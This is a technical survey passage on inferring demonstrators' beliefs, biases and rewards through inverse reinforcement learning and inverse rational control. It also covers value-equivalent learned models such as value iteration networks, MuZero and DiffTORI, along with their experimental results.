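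Requiring competence is also a problem if the aim is to explain mistakes. Richens and colleagues' main theorem covers agents whose success shows that they understand the environment, so it excludes the Lunar Lander players who underestimated gravity. The variant for believed dynamics could cover them in principle, but 100,000 tasks are too many for a human player. It is more realistic to assume that a few parameters, such as the strength of gravity, describe the player's beliefs, and to estimate these from a small number of tasks with known goals.

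## Recovering an agent's beliefs and goals from demonstrations

An analyst can fit the reward and the believed dynamics together from the same demonstrations, or can fit one of them on tasks where the other is known and hold that estimate fixed afterwards. For instance, if a player's goal is known, the player's choices are evidence only about their beliefs.

Fitting an agent's beliefs and goals together requires no special tasks, but it needs restrictions to determine whether an unexpected choice reflects an unusual preference or an unusual belief. Fitting them in sequence avoids this problem if the beliefs stay the same across tasks. Three studies published between 2016 and 2019 show what these approaches can do and where they fail. Later researchers have mostly looked for better restrictions.

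### Fitting rewards and transitions together

Expert demonstrations are a poor source of data about dynamics because experts mostly take sensible actions in sensible places. An analyst who only counts what followed each action will have few examples of other actions or places. But an expert's choices also provide evidence about the actions the expert avoided. Someone who always walks around a forest probably expects to move slowly inside it, or dislikes being there.

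Herman and colleagues used this information by fitting the actions and the observed next states at the same time. Their method maximises

$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t|s_t;\theta_R,\theta_B)+\log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t;\theta_T)\Big],$$

where $\theta_R$ holds the parameters of the reward, $\theta_B$ those of the believed dynamics, and $\theta_T$ those of the true dynamics. The gradient of the first term comes from the recursion for Q-values described earlier. The second term is the usual way to fit a transition model to recorded outcomes.

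The method's test environment was a satellite photograph divided into squares of forest and open terrain. A simulated agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. In the open, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise had a random outcome. The agent therefore had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for reaching the goal and one for the brightness of each square, which favoured roads.

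The learner had to find the two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. The transition parameters were nine sets of probabilities over five possible outcomes, with one set for each direction in each kind of terrain and one for staying.

Herman and colleagues compared the joint fit with two alternatives. One used the same reward-learning method but kept the transition model fixed at an estimate made by counting outcomes. The other, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fits the reward without solving a planning problem. The joint fit gave the highest probability to new demonstrations from the true agent, and the difference was statistically significant with more than three training demonstrations. Its transition probabilities and policy were also closer to the true ones, and it kept its lead when they transferred the learned models to a second map.

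The experiment posed a much easier problem than the general one. There were only two reward weights, and every forest square shared the same transition probabilities. More importantly, the experiment assumed that the believed and true dynamics were equal. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. It was correct for the simulated agent, which planned with the true probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an expert's choices can improve an estimate of the true dynamics, but it didn't test whether the method can recover a mistaken belief.

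A joint fit that assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct may match the data perfectly even when those beliefs are wrong. For example, the earlier demonstrator values a risky prize at 4 and believes that it comes half the time. If it really comes 80% of the time, the fit will match the recorded outcomes with $p=0.8$ and the choices with $r=2.5$, because the choices depend only on the product $pr=2$. The estimated value of the prize is then more than a third too low, and the fit misses the demonstrator's pessimism.

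Giving the believed dynamics separate parameters would remove the assumption, but the recorded outcomes would then provide no evidence about the expert's beliefs. Herman and colleagues left this case to future work. They suggested that comparing the believed and actual dynamics might produce a policy better than the expert's, presumably by using a more accurate model to pursue the expert's goals.

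### Learning beliefs where the goal is known

In the study that included Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues wanted to find mistaken beliefs, so they learned the believed dynamics from tasks with known rewards. They gave each training task $i$ its own Q-function, $Q_i$, and made all the tasks share one model of the believed dynamics, $\hat P$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a|s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

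where $D_i$ holds the demonstrations for task $i$, and

$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The first term is the imitation loss. The soft Bellman error $\delta_i$ is the gap between a Q-value and the value that a one-step lookahead gives under the believed dynamics $\hat P$. If every $\delta_i$ is zero, the Q-values are those of a soft planner that uses $\hat P$. The constant $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty for nonzero errors.

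This method fits the Q-values and the believed dynamics together, with a penalty on the Bellman error, instead of backpropagating through a full planning run. A mismatch between predicted and demonstrated choices first changes the Q-values, and the penalty then adjusts the believed dynamics to fit them. Su and Judd's approach to economic models similarly treats the values as extra unknowns, but here the penalty enforces the Bellman equation only approximately. If the penalty weight $\rho$ is small, the Q-values can therefore reproduce behaviour that $\hat P$ doesn't fully explain. The advantage is that the method can handle continuous states, because it can check the Bellman error on a sample of states instead of solving the whole planning problem after every update.

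#### Why one task is not enough

Even with a known reward, demonstrations from a single task can be consistent with absurd beliefs about what actions do. For example, if a player on a grid keeps pressing "left" when the target is to the right, the inferred belief can be that "left" jumps straight to the target. The same kind of belief could explain any other odd key press.

Reddy and colleagues used two regularisers, which are restrictions that steer training away from such solutions. The first was to train on several tasks. The believed effect of "left" in a given square must be the same for every target, so a model that assumes the player believes "left" jumps to one target will make wrong predictions when the player is heading for another.

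The second regulariser assumes that the player may be confused about which action does what, but not about what is physically possible. If $P$ is the true transition model, the believed one has the form

$$\hat P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{a'}P(s'|s,a')\,f(a'|s,a),$$

where $f(a'|s,a)$ is the probability that a player who takes action $a$ means to produce the effect of action $a'$. A player can then believe that "left" moves down, but not that it jumps across the map. On a seven-by-seven grid with four actions, this reduces the free probabilities in each square from 192 to 12.

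They tested both regularisers on a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One simulated player mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, while another's confusion varied from place to place. More training tasks made the estimates of the players' beliefs more accurate. The restriction to possible moves helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied. Consistent confusion was also much easier to learn, as one would expect, since every square provides evidence about the same mistake.

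In a second simulation, the player pushed an object around a plane with four arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the player believed that they controlled velocity and that the object had no inertia, so the object overshot or circled the target. The method correctly recovered this belief from 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each.

#### What the Lunar Lander players revealed

The researchers knew the right answer in both simulations, but they had no such check for the 12 people who played Lunar Lander. The game's nine possible landing sites gave nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 episodes with the ordinary controls and 45 with assistance. The researchers balanced the order, so presumably about half the players started with each.

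The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed, but the program could only run the game forwards and had no equations to differentiate. Reddy and colleagues therefore drew 100 random combinations of the settings and learned a weight for each combination. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they also searched over speed alone, with the rest at their defaults. This search produced the slower game described earlier.

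With assistance based on the slower game, players landed more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between actions more often, with 84 actions per minute instead of 18, and flew 30% more slowly on average.

Reddy and colleagues take these results as evidence that the learned beliefs are accurate. The results are evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed, because making a fast, unstable craft respond more gently might help any player, whatever they believed. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed a third condition that slowed the craft by an amount unrelated to the fitted model.

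The researchers trained each participant's assistance on the pooled unassisted play of earlier participants. Fitting a model to each participant's own data produced the same result. The players may have shared a misconception, or 100 candidate settings may have been too few to reveal differences between the players.

In continuous tasks, the method works only with simple models of belief. Reddy and colleagues say their experiments used at most seven parameters, although the arrow-key simulation fitted eight, and write that larger models would need better regularisation. A seven-parameter model can represent a pilot who misjudges the engine, but not one who misunderstands how the craft tips only in some positions.

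#### From known beliefs to unknown goals

Reddy and colleagues used the grid with scrambled keys for the reward-learning experiment described earlier. Standard inverse reinforcement learning succeeded there only with an estimate of the player's beliefs. They judged each inferred reward by how much true reward a policy collected when optimising it.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a variant of Herman and colleagues' method that inferred the rewards and beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method, which learns the beliefs first. The comparison was uneven because the two-stage method had demonstrations with known rewards to learn from, but it is still informative because those demonstrations are what the two-stage approach adds. Reddy and colleagues point out that their method can also run with unknown rewards, but this usually makes the correct beliefs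 too difficult to find.

### Learning the planner itself

People make mistakes for reasons other than a wrong transition model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes mistakes are random can't tell that the student underestimated the work. One who assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

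Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's whole planning procedure, including its biases, instead of choosing a bias in advance. They used a value iteration network, which takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards are known, backpropagation can train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies. Once the network is trained, its weights can be held fixed while backpropagation adjusts the reward instead.

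Since every reward fits some planner, this requires extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. They then tried two further assumptions, each with its own training method:

- The analyst knows the rewards for some of the maps. Training first fits the planner on those maps, then infers the rewards on the others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. Training first teaches the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

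#### Twelve demonstrators with different faults

The experiments used 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. Six simulated demonstrators chose the best action according to their own calculations:

- One was optimal.
- One looked only a short distance ahead.
- Two overvalued immediate rewards. The "naive" one didn't foresee that it would give in to temptation, while the "sophisticated" one planned around it.
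- Two had mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. The "overconfident" one thought the likeliest outcome of a move was even likelier than it was, and the "underconfident" one thought the opposite.

The other six had the same faults but also chose partly at random, taking better actions with higher probability. Shah and colleagues call this Boltzmann noise. They supplied 8,000 policies for each demonstrator. When the method used known rewards, 7,000 of the policies came with rewards and the other 1,000 were for testing reward inference.

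To score an inferred reward, they gave it to an optimal planner and measured the true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. They also moved the walls while keeping the rewards in place, and measured how often the inferred planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions. In the table below, the averages for the two groups of six and for the predictions are calculated from the results for each demonstrator.

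| How the analyst obtained the planner | Reward, all 12 | Reward, 6 without noise | Reward, 6 with noise | Actions predicted after walls moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained first on maps with known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network started as optimal, then trained jointly with rewards | 86.4% | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Network started as optimal, then trained in alternation with rewards | 85.0% | 84% | 86% | 61% |
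| Network trained jointly with rewards, without an optimal start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 71.9% | 96% | 48% | 24% |

(Shah and colleagues' text and table use different labels for the second method. The text gives 86.2% as the score of "Algorithm 2" on the optimal demonstrator, but the table lists that figure under alternating training. The joint version, which the text describes as the original algorithm, scored 88.5%.)

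#### Exact planning and wrong assumptions

According to the abstract, learning the planner helps, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network "dwarfs" this benefit. The evidence is that, when the demonstrator was optimal, backpropagating through exact soft value iteration recovered a reward worth 98.1% of the maximum, about ten percentage points more than the learned planners achieved.

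The exact planner was far less reliable when its assumptions were wrong. For the demonstrator whose only fault was Boltzmann noise, it scored 8.7%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 91.4%. The exact planner also did worse than both main learned methods on average across all 12 demonstrators. The abstract's conclusion therefore holds for demonstrators without noise, but not for the whole set.

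This failure is surprising because soft value iteration is supposed to allow for random choices. The network that modeled the demonstrator as optimal had almost the same pattern of results, including 8.5% on the Boltzmann demonstrator. This suggests that both planners fitted rewards to random moves as if the moves were deliberate. The experiment included only one exact planner, so it doesn't show how well an exact planner with a suitable level of noise would have done.

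The learned planners had little advantage for the two demonstrators with mistaken beliefs, which are the most relevant to learning believed dynamics. For the overconfident demonstrator without noise, training on known rewards gave 82.1%, less than the 87.5% from assuming that the demonstrator was optimal. With noise, it gave 79.2%, compared with 84.1% from assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator. Joint training did better than the best fixed assumption in three of the four mistaken-belief cases, but by at most 2.2 points. The clearest gains were for noisy demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards, where training on known rewards gave almost 99% and assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator gave about 76%.

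Shah and colleagues suggest why wrongly assuming an optimal demonstrator often did so little harm. If a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an analyst who assumes optimality can still work out which square it is, and an optimal planner needs to know little else to score well. The test was therefore lenient, and errors in the inferred reward would probably lower scores more on a task that required trade-offs between several goals.

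#### Good predictions from a useless reward

Without the optimal start, joint training produced rewards that were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted actions best after the walls had moved, for every one of the 12 demonstrators. Exact soft value iteration had the opposite result. It recovered excellent rewards from the demonstrators without noise, but predicted only 24% of actions, when guessing among the five available actions would give 20%. (Many squares had several equally good actions, which made it hard for any method to score highly.)

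This is probably because the network and the reward adapted to each other. A trained network can predict behaviour accurately even when its reward uses an unusual convention, such as high numbers for squares to avoid. The same numbers have a different meaning in a planner that treats higher rewards as better. The sign-reversed planner described earlier is the simplest example.

Moving the walls changes the environment, so accurate predictions afterward would normally count as evidence that the recovered reward explains the agent's behavior. In this experiment, they showed only that the planner and reward worked well together. Giving the reward to a different planner revealed the problem, but this test requires knowing the true reward, which is possible only in a simulation.

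The optimal start prevented the problem by fixing, at least roughly, how the network turns rewards into actions before it adapts to the demonstrator. Known rewards have the same effect. Shah and colleagues conclude that agents will need a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on known facts about human biases. Their demonstrators were all simulated, and they acknowledge that people may well have different biases in different tasks.

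### Priors on what the demonstrator believes

Bayesian methods restrict the possible explanations less strictly. They assign each one a prior, its probability before seeing the data, then update it according to how well the explanation predicts the demonstrations. Most apply this only to the reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the transition model fixed in its main method, because the probabilities of the recorded outcomes are then the same for every candidate reward and cancel out. An appendix extends the method to unknown transitions.

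Wei and colleagues put a prior on the believed dynamics as well. For each recorded step, their method maximises the average of

$$\log\pi(a|s;\theta_R,\theta_B)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'|s,a;\theta_B).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the analyst assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate of the believed dynamics depends only on the demonstrator's choices. At a very high $\lambda$, the estimate must match the recorded outcomes wherever there are data.

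They illustrated the effect on a five-by-five grid, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. The learner saw 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. With $\lambda=0.001$, the learned model often included illegal diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. The joint fit had accounted for the expert's choices partly by attributing too much optimism to the expert, as the gradient for transition probabilities tends to do. A larger $\lambda$ made these moves rarer.

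The rewards improved too. Each square's reward was the probability that it was the target, so the true goal should have received 1. It received 0.21 with $\lambda=0.001$, 0.43 with $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.41 with $\lambda=10$. A two-stage method, which fitted the transition model to outcomes and then froze it, gave the goal 0.36, and its illegal moves pointed in random directions. Even with an expert who knew the dynamics, the best setting left much of the probability on other squares, mostly near the goal.

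Wei and colleagues say the weakest setting is similar to Herman and colleagues' method. The comparison is fair for the version with separate believed dynamics, but not for the terrain experiment, where the recorded outcomes had full weight, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$.

#### Beliefs that make a policy robust

A high $\lambda$ also helps protect the learner's policy from errors in the learned model. It forces the model to be accurate wherever there are data, while the rest of the objective rewards the expert's recorded behaviour and penalises high predicted values for the learner's policy. Training can lower those predicted values by making the model pessimistic about situations outside the data, which steers the policy away from them.

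Wei and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking and running robots. The learner had ten expert demonstrations and a larger set of recorded movements from other policies. Their two methods outperformed the alternatives in six of nine combinations of robot and data, and came very close to the best in two more. The method that solved the full joint problem usually scored higher than the simpler one, but its training was less stable.

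The pessimism would be misleading as an explanation of the expert, because an expert runner's choice of stride doesn't imply that it expects disaster from every other stride. Assuming accurate beliefs is also the wrong starting point for demonstrators such as the Lunar Lander players. Wei and colleagues propose priors for biased human demonstrators as future work.

One possible prior is that people simplify. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) considers a demonstrator with limited mental resources who plans with a simpler version of the true dynamics. To interpret the demonstrator's behaviour, the observer has to work out which simplification they are using. On a grid, for example, the demonstrator might walk towards a wall because they are planning as if it weren't there. This prior leaves far fewer candidate beliefs than allowing any transition model. It would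 not suit a demonstrator who has mixed up two keys, because that belief is wrong but no simpler than the truth.

### Inverse rational control in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the problem, because animals can't see everything that matters to their decisions. A foraging animal, for example, may not know whether food has grown back in a place it emptied earlier. It has to estimate this from the time since its last visit and how quickly it assumes food returns. If it comes back too early, it may be overestimating the rate of regrowth, or it may not mind the walk.

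Inverse rational control treats an animal as acting optimally under its own assumptions about the world, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers the animal's assumed dynamics, its subjective rewards and costs, and its changing estimate of what it can't see. Earlier methods usually inferred only some of these. Inverse optimal control, for instance, learned an agent's model of the world but assumed the researcher knew its rewards.

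The first version of the method used a limited set of states. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) and its 2020 version extend the approach to continuous states and actions. Planning is done in advance, during training, so there is no new planning problem to solve for each candidate explanation. Training produces a family of optimal agents that covers a range of assumptions and rewards, and the researcher then searches this range for the agent whose actions best match the observed ones. Because each candidate has few parameters, with stated meanings, the result is easier to interpret than a learned network.

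The researcher must choose the range of possible tasks before fitting. Wei and colleagues object that this rules out settings where the distribution of tasks is unknown. The method also can't recover a belief outside the range, and will instead return the nearest substitute that fits.

The main evidence so far comes from simulated agents. The 2020 paper recovers the assumptions and rewards of an agent whose true parameters the researchers knew. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* does the same for agents in a foraging task. It also proposes a way to use the inferred thoughts to interpret neural recordings, and tests it on simulated neural data. These checks are necessary before applying the method to animals, but the simulated agents were built to plan optimally within the range that the method searches. If an animal used a rule of thumb instead, the method might still assign it a precise-looking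 set of beliefs and rewards.

Experiments with people can reduce the number of unknowns by controlling the environment. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, a computer shows a target and the subject's cursor, so the researcher knows the true state and dynamics. The researcher then estimates how uncertain the subject is about both positions, how effortful the subject finds each movement, how variable the movements are, and how the subject's internal model differs from the real one. Several of these could have similar effects. For example, a subject who follows the target sluggishly may find movement effortful, see poorly, or expect the target to turn back.

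A demonstrator's goals can also change during a demonstration. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* estimates how an animal's beliefs about reward probabilities, its confidence in them and its curiosity change over time. Curiosity can explain why an animal sometimes picks the option from which it expects less reward, but including it adds another unknown at every moment. The method keeps the estimation manageable by assuming that curiosity changes continuously. According to *Computational elements of natural vision*, laboratory tasks can now include more features of everyday behaviour, such as long sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes, and still be simple enough to model.

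### Asking the demonstrator

Researchers can also change what the demonstrator pays attention to and see how the behaviour changes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for a robot that learns a reward from a person. In the first demonstrations, the person may neglect some features of the task, such as how close the robot's arm passes to a fragile object. The robot identifies features that the demonstrations leave unclear and asks the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to them.

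The analysis assumes that the person's reward stays the same across both rounds and only their attention changes. It therefore treats the second round as strong evidence about the features the person was asked to consider and weak evidence about the others. Without this distinction, a robot might conclude that the person doesn't care about the fragile object when they just weren't thinking about it.

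This method concerns attention rather than beliefs about dynamics, but a similar experiment could test those beliefs. An instructor could tell a Lunar Lander player how strong gravity is, or let the player practise with the engine, and then record more landings. If the player now brakes earlier, the late braking probably came from a mistaken belief. If nothing changes, the player may have already known how strong gravity was but reacted too slowly, or may not have minded a hard landing.

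## Models trained only to make the planner act well

If the goal is only to make a planner act well, the loss can measure its actions, its value estimates or the reward it collects, without comparing predicted next states with real ones. Training then corrects an error in the transition model only if the error increases the loss, and even then it may adjust the learned reward function instead.

### Walls that turn into penalties

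This happens in the value iteration network, whose transition kernels can't represent walls, so the reward has to make up for it. On the three-by-three grid, the kernel for "right" takes the agent from the middle-left square into the wall at the centre.

Tamar and colleagues plotted the rewards their network had learned. The reward was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal, and the same slightly negative value everywhere else. They point out that the network's rewards and transitions are "not necessarily the true" ones.

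Suppose the network gives the centre square a reward of −5, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 at the goal. From the middle square on the left, the Q-value for going right is then $-5+0.9\times0.9=-4.19$, compared with 0.81 for going up. An agent that goes right actually bumps into the wall and wastes one move, so the true Q-value is $0.9\times0.81=0.729$. Going up is best either way, so the planner makes the right choice. But the network puts the gap between the two actions at 5, about 60 times the true gap of 0.081. If moves sometimes slipped sideways, the planner would take needless detours to stay away from walls.

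A penalty of 0.9 is enough to keep the planner out of walls on any map where it can reach the goal, because the wall square's own value can't exceed 1. A penalty of 5 or 500 produces the same routes, so the size of the penalty matters little for planning. But larger penalties make the network assign higher probability to the demonstrated moves, which lowers the imitation loss, so training tends to push the penalty well past 0.9.

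An analyst who read this reward map as a preference would conclude that the demonstrator hates walls and would give up several goals to avoid touching one. The mistake is harmless while walls are impassable and the planner's transition model is correct, because the agent never enters a wall and so never receives the penalty. But if someone gives the same reward to a robot that can climb over low walls with one extra move, the robot will walk around every wall, however long the detour, when the demonstrator would have climbed. The slightly negative reward on open floor is misleading too, because it suggests a dislike of walking when a demonstrator who only prefers to reach the goal sooner would take the same routes.

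A planning model can also be useful when it leaves out most of the environment. In another experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained a network to find pages on a simplified version of Wikipedia. It planned on a graph of only the top two levels of categories, less than 3% of the site. From random starting pages, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000 searches, compared with 304 for a network without a planner. From the front page, where each link already gives good clues, planning made almost no difference.

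### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues worked out when a wrong model is good enough for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which performs one step of evaluating a policy $\pi$. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state,

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ be the same operator with a learned reward and transition model. Choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal V$. For these, the learned model is value equivalent to the environment if

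$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

For example, suppose a courier can stay at home, which is worth 4, or take a ferry. In one model, the ferry always goes to a town worth 5. In another, it goes to a town worth 10 or a town worth 0, with equal probability. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no fare, the ferry has a Q-value of 4.5 in both models, so the courier should take it. If the value of the town worth 10 drops to 2, the ferry's Q-value is still 4.5 in the first model but falls to 0.9 in the second. The best choice then depends on which model is right, and the courier can't determine that from the old values.

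More generally, if two transition models $P$ and $\tilde P$ agree under the values $v$, and the values change to $v'$, the Q-values then differ by

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\tilde P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big]\big[v'(s')-v(s')\big].$$

The difference is zero if every value changes by the same amount, but it can be large if values change in states that the two models reach with different probabilities.

Adding policies and functions to the requirement leaves fewer equivalent models. In the earlier case of ten states and four actions, the transition model has 360 free probabilities. Grimm and colleagues show that it is enough to check four policies, one that always takes the first action, one that always takes the second, and so on, because equivalence for those implies equivalence for all policies. With five linearly independent functions, at most 200 free dimensions remain, and with ten, only the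 true transition model is left. This agrees with Letcher and colleagues' result that an analyst may need as many goals as there are states.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that each policy in a chosen set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. They don't require correct updates for arbitrary functions, because planning doesn't need them. They prove that if the values match for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. The model may be wrong about anything that doesn't affect value, such as the background of an image. In a simulated building with four rooms, one of these models predicted diagonal moves that the environment doesn't allow, but its errors canceled out so that every policy had the right value.

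This guarantee is hard to meet. Ten states and four actions allow 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and leaving out one can break the guarantee if it is the only optimal policy.

### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero, which DeepMind researchers published in 2020, is the best-known program that learns a model this way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and reached state-of-the-art performance on Atari video games.

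MuZero has three neural networks. The first turns the current observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second, the dynamics network, takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a value and a policy from a hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search that tries sequences of actions inside the model. The predicted policy, known as the policy prior, directs the search towards promising actions.

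For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics network for $K$ steps. The loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(\hat r_k,r_k)+\ell^v(\hat v_k,z_k)+\ell^p(\hat\pi_k,\pi_k)\Big].$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real one. The second compares the predicted value with $z_k$, the rewards over the next few real steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The third compares the predicted policy with $\pi_k$, the share of the search devoted to each action. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the dynamics network learns only from these three terms. It can represent the next state in any way that leads to the right rewards, values and policies.

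MuZero is the most closely studied case of a transition model trained without being made to match real states. It isn't a differentiable planner in the strict sense, because gradients pass through the $K$ steps of the model but not through the search, which only supplies targets.

Grimm and colleagues (2021) showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on how far the model is from proper value equivalence, but only for the policy currently collecting data. They added a loss for the value functions of earlier policies, which gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

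### What MuZero's model gets right and wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates policies in three deterministic games. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each model at several points in training. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the game gave.

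The first test used the easiest case, the policy that had collected the training data. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model had been trained to predict that many steps ahead, so it wasn't fully value equivalent even for this policy.

Next, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better, later policies. This seriously limits planning, because searching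 more thoroughly won't find a better policy if the model undervalues it. The effect was less clear in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few to separate good policies from bad ones.

In a final test, they measured how much planning with the model could improve on the policy prior. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced MuZero's value estimates in the search with random play inside the model. They compared searches that used the policy prior with searches that used a uniform prior over actions. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search with the game's real dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, it beat the prior alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout.

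This is partly because the policy prior keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in Cart Pole, where searches that used the prior explored action sequences with smaller prediction errors. The test was harsher than normal play because it removed the value estimates. When the search used those estimates, it clearly outperformed MuZero's policy prior throughout training.

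MuZero may usually need to plan only a few steps ahead. Across eight tasks, Hamrick and colleagues compared the full program with reduced versions, scoring a random policy as 0% and the full program as 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead during training had a median score of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Planning two steps ahead did surprisingly well, even in Go. If most of the benefit comes from short searches during training, the model's errors ten steps ahead rarely matter.

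*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that the hidden states predicted by the dynamics network can drift away from those the first network computes from real observations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the pictures roughly followed the real game even over long sequences. In three Atari games, balls, ghosts and scores blurred or disappeared, and the predictions got much worse beyond the five steps used in training.

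A model can break the rules of a game and still be useful. In one example from Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, Black had already won, but the search continued past the end of the game and let White complete a row too. The predicted value still favoured Black. On average, predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game should have ended. In Go, the search also benefited from averaging the values of many hidden states, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

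### Why better predictions can mean worse control

The main argument for training a model on values is that no model of limited size can represent everything. The standard alternative, maximum likelihood, trains the model to predict every detail of the next state by making the observed next states as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that isn't value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists. They compared the two approaches in the four-room grid and in a simple game of catch, limiting the complexity of the transition model. Planners with models trained for value equivalence did better in every comparison, especially under the tightest limits.

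Objective mismatch is the general problem that a model with lower prediction error isn't necessarily better for control. For example, suppose one model predicts a car's position with an error of 1 cm on 99% of steps and 40 cm on the 1% just before an obstacle. Its mean squared error is about 17 cm². A second model that is always wrong by 5 cm has a mean squared error of 25 cm². The first model predicts better on average, but a planner that uses it is much more likely to crash.

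Training a model directly on the relevant facts can still work better when those facts are known. Tamar and colleagues trained a value iteration network to plan routes across images of Mars, with only the correct routes as training data, and it succeeded 84.8% of the time. An ordinary planner succeeded 90.3% of the time when they gave it the output of an image classifier trained on the true locations of the obstacles. Those locations were exactly what the planner needed, so none of the classifier's training went to predicting irrelevant details.

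### DiffTORI

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffTORI*, address objective mismatch by sending a gradient through the planner. They start from TD-MPC, an existing method that turns an image into a hidden state $z_t$ and learns to predict rewards, values and next hidden states. Its planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over a short horizon, plus the predicted value at the end. DiffTORI replaces this planner with a differentiable one and adds a term to the loss:

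$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\mathcal L_{\text{value}}+\big\|d_\theta(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2-c_0\,\tilde Q\big(s_t,a(\theta)\big).$$

This version omits the weights on the first three terms. Here $d_\theta$ is the transition model for hidden states, $a(\theta)$ is the action the planner chooses, and $\tilde Q$ is a separately trained estimate of how good that action is. The gradient of the last term passes through the whole plan, so it changes the transition model and reward in whatever way leads to better actions.

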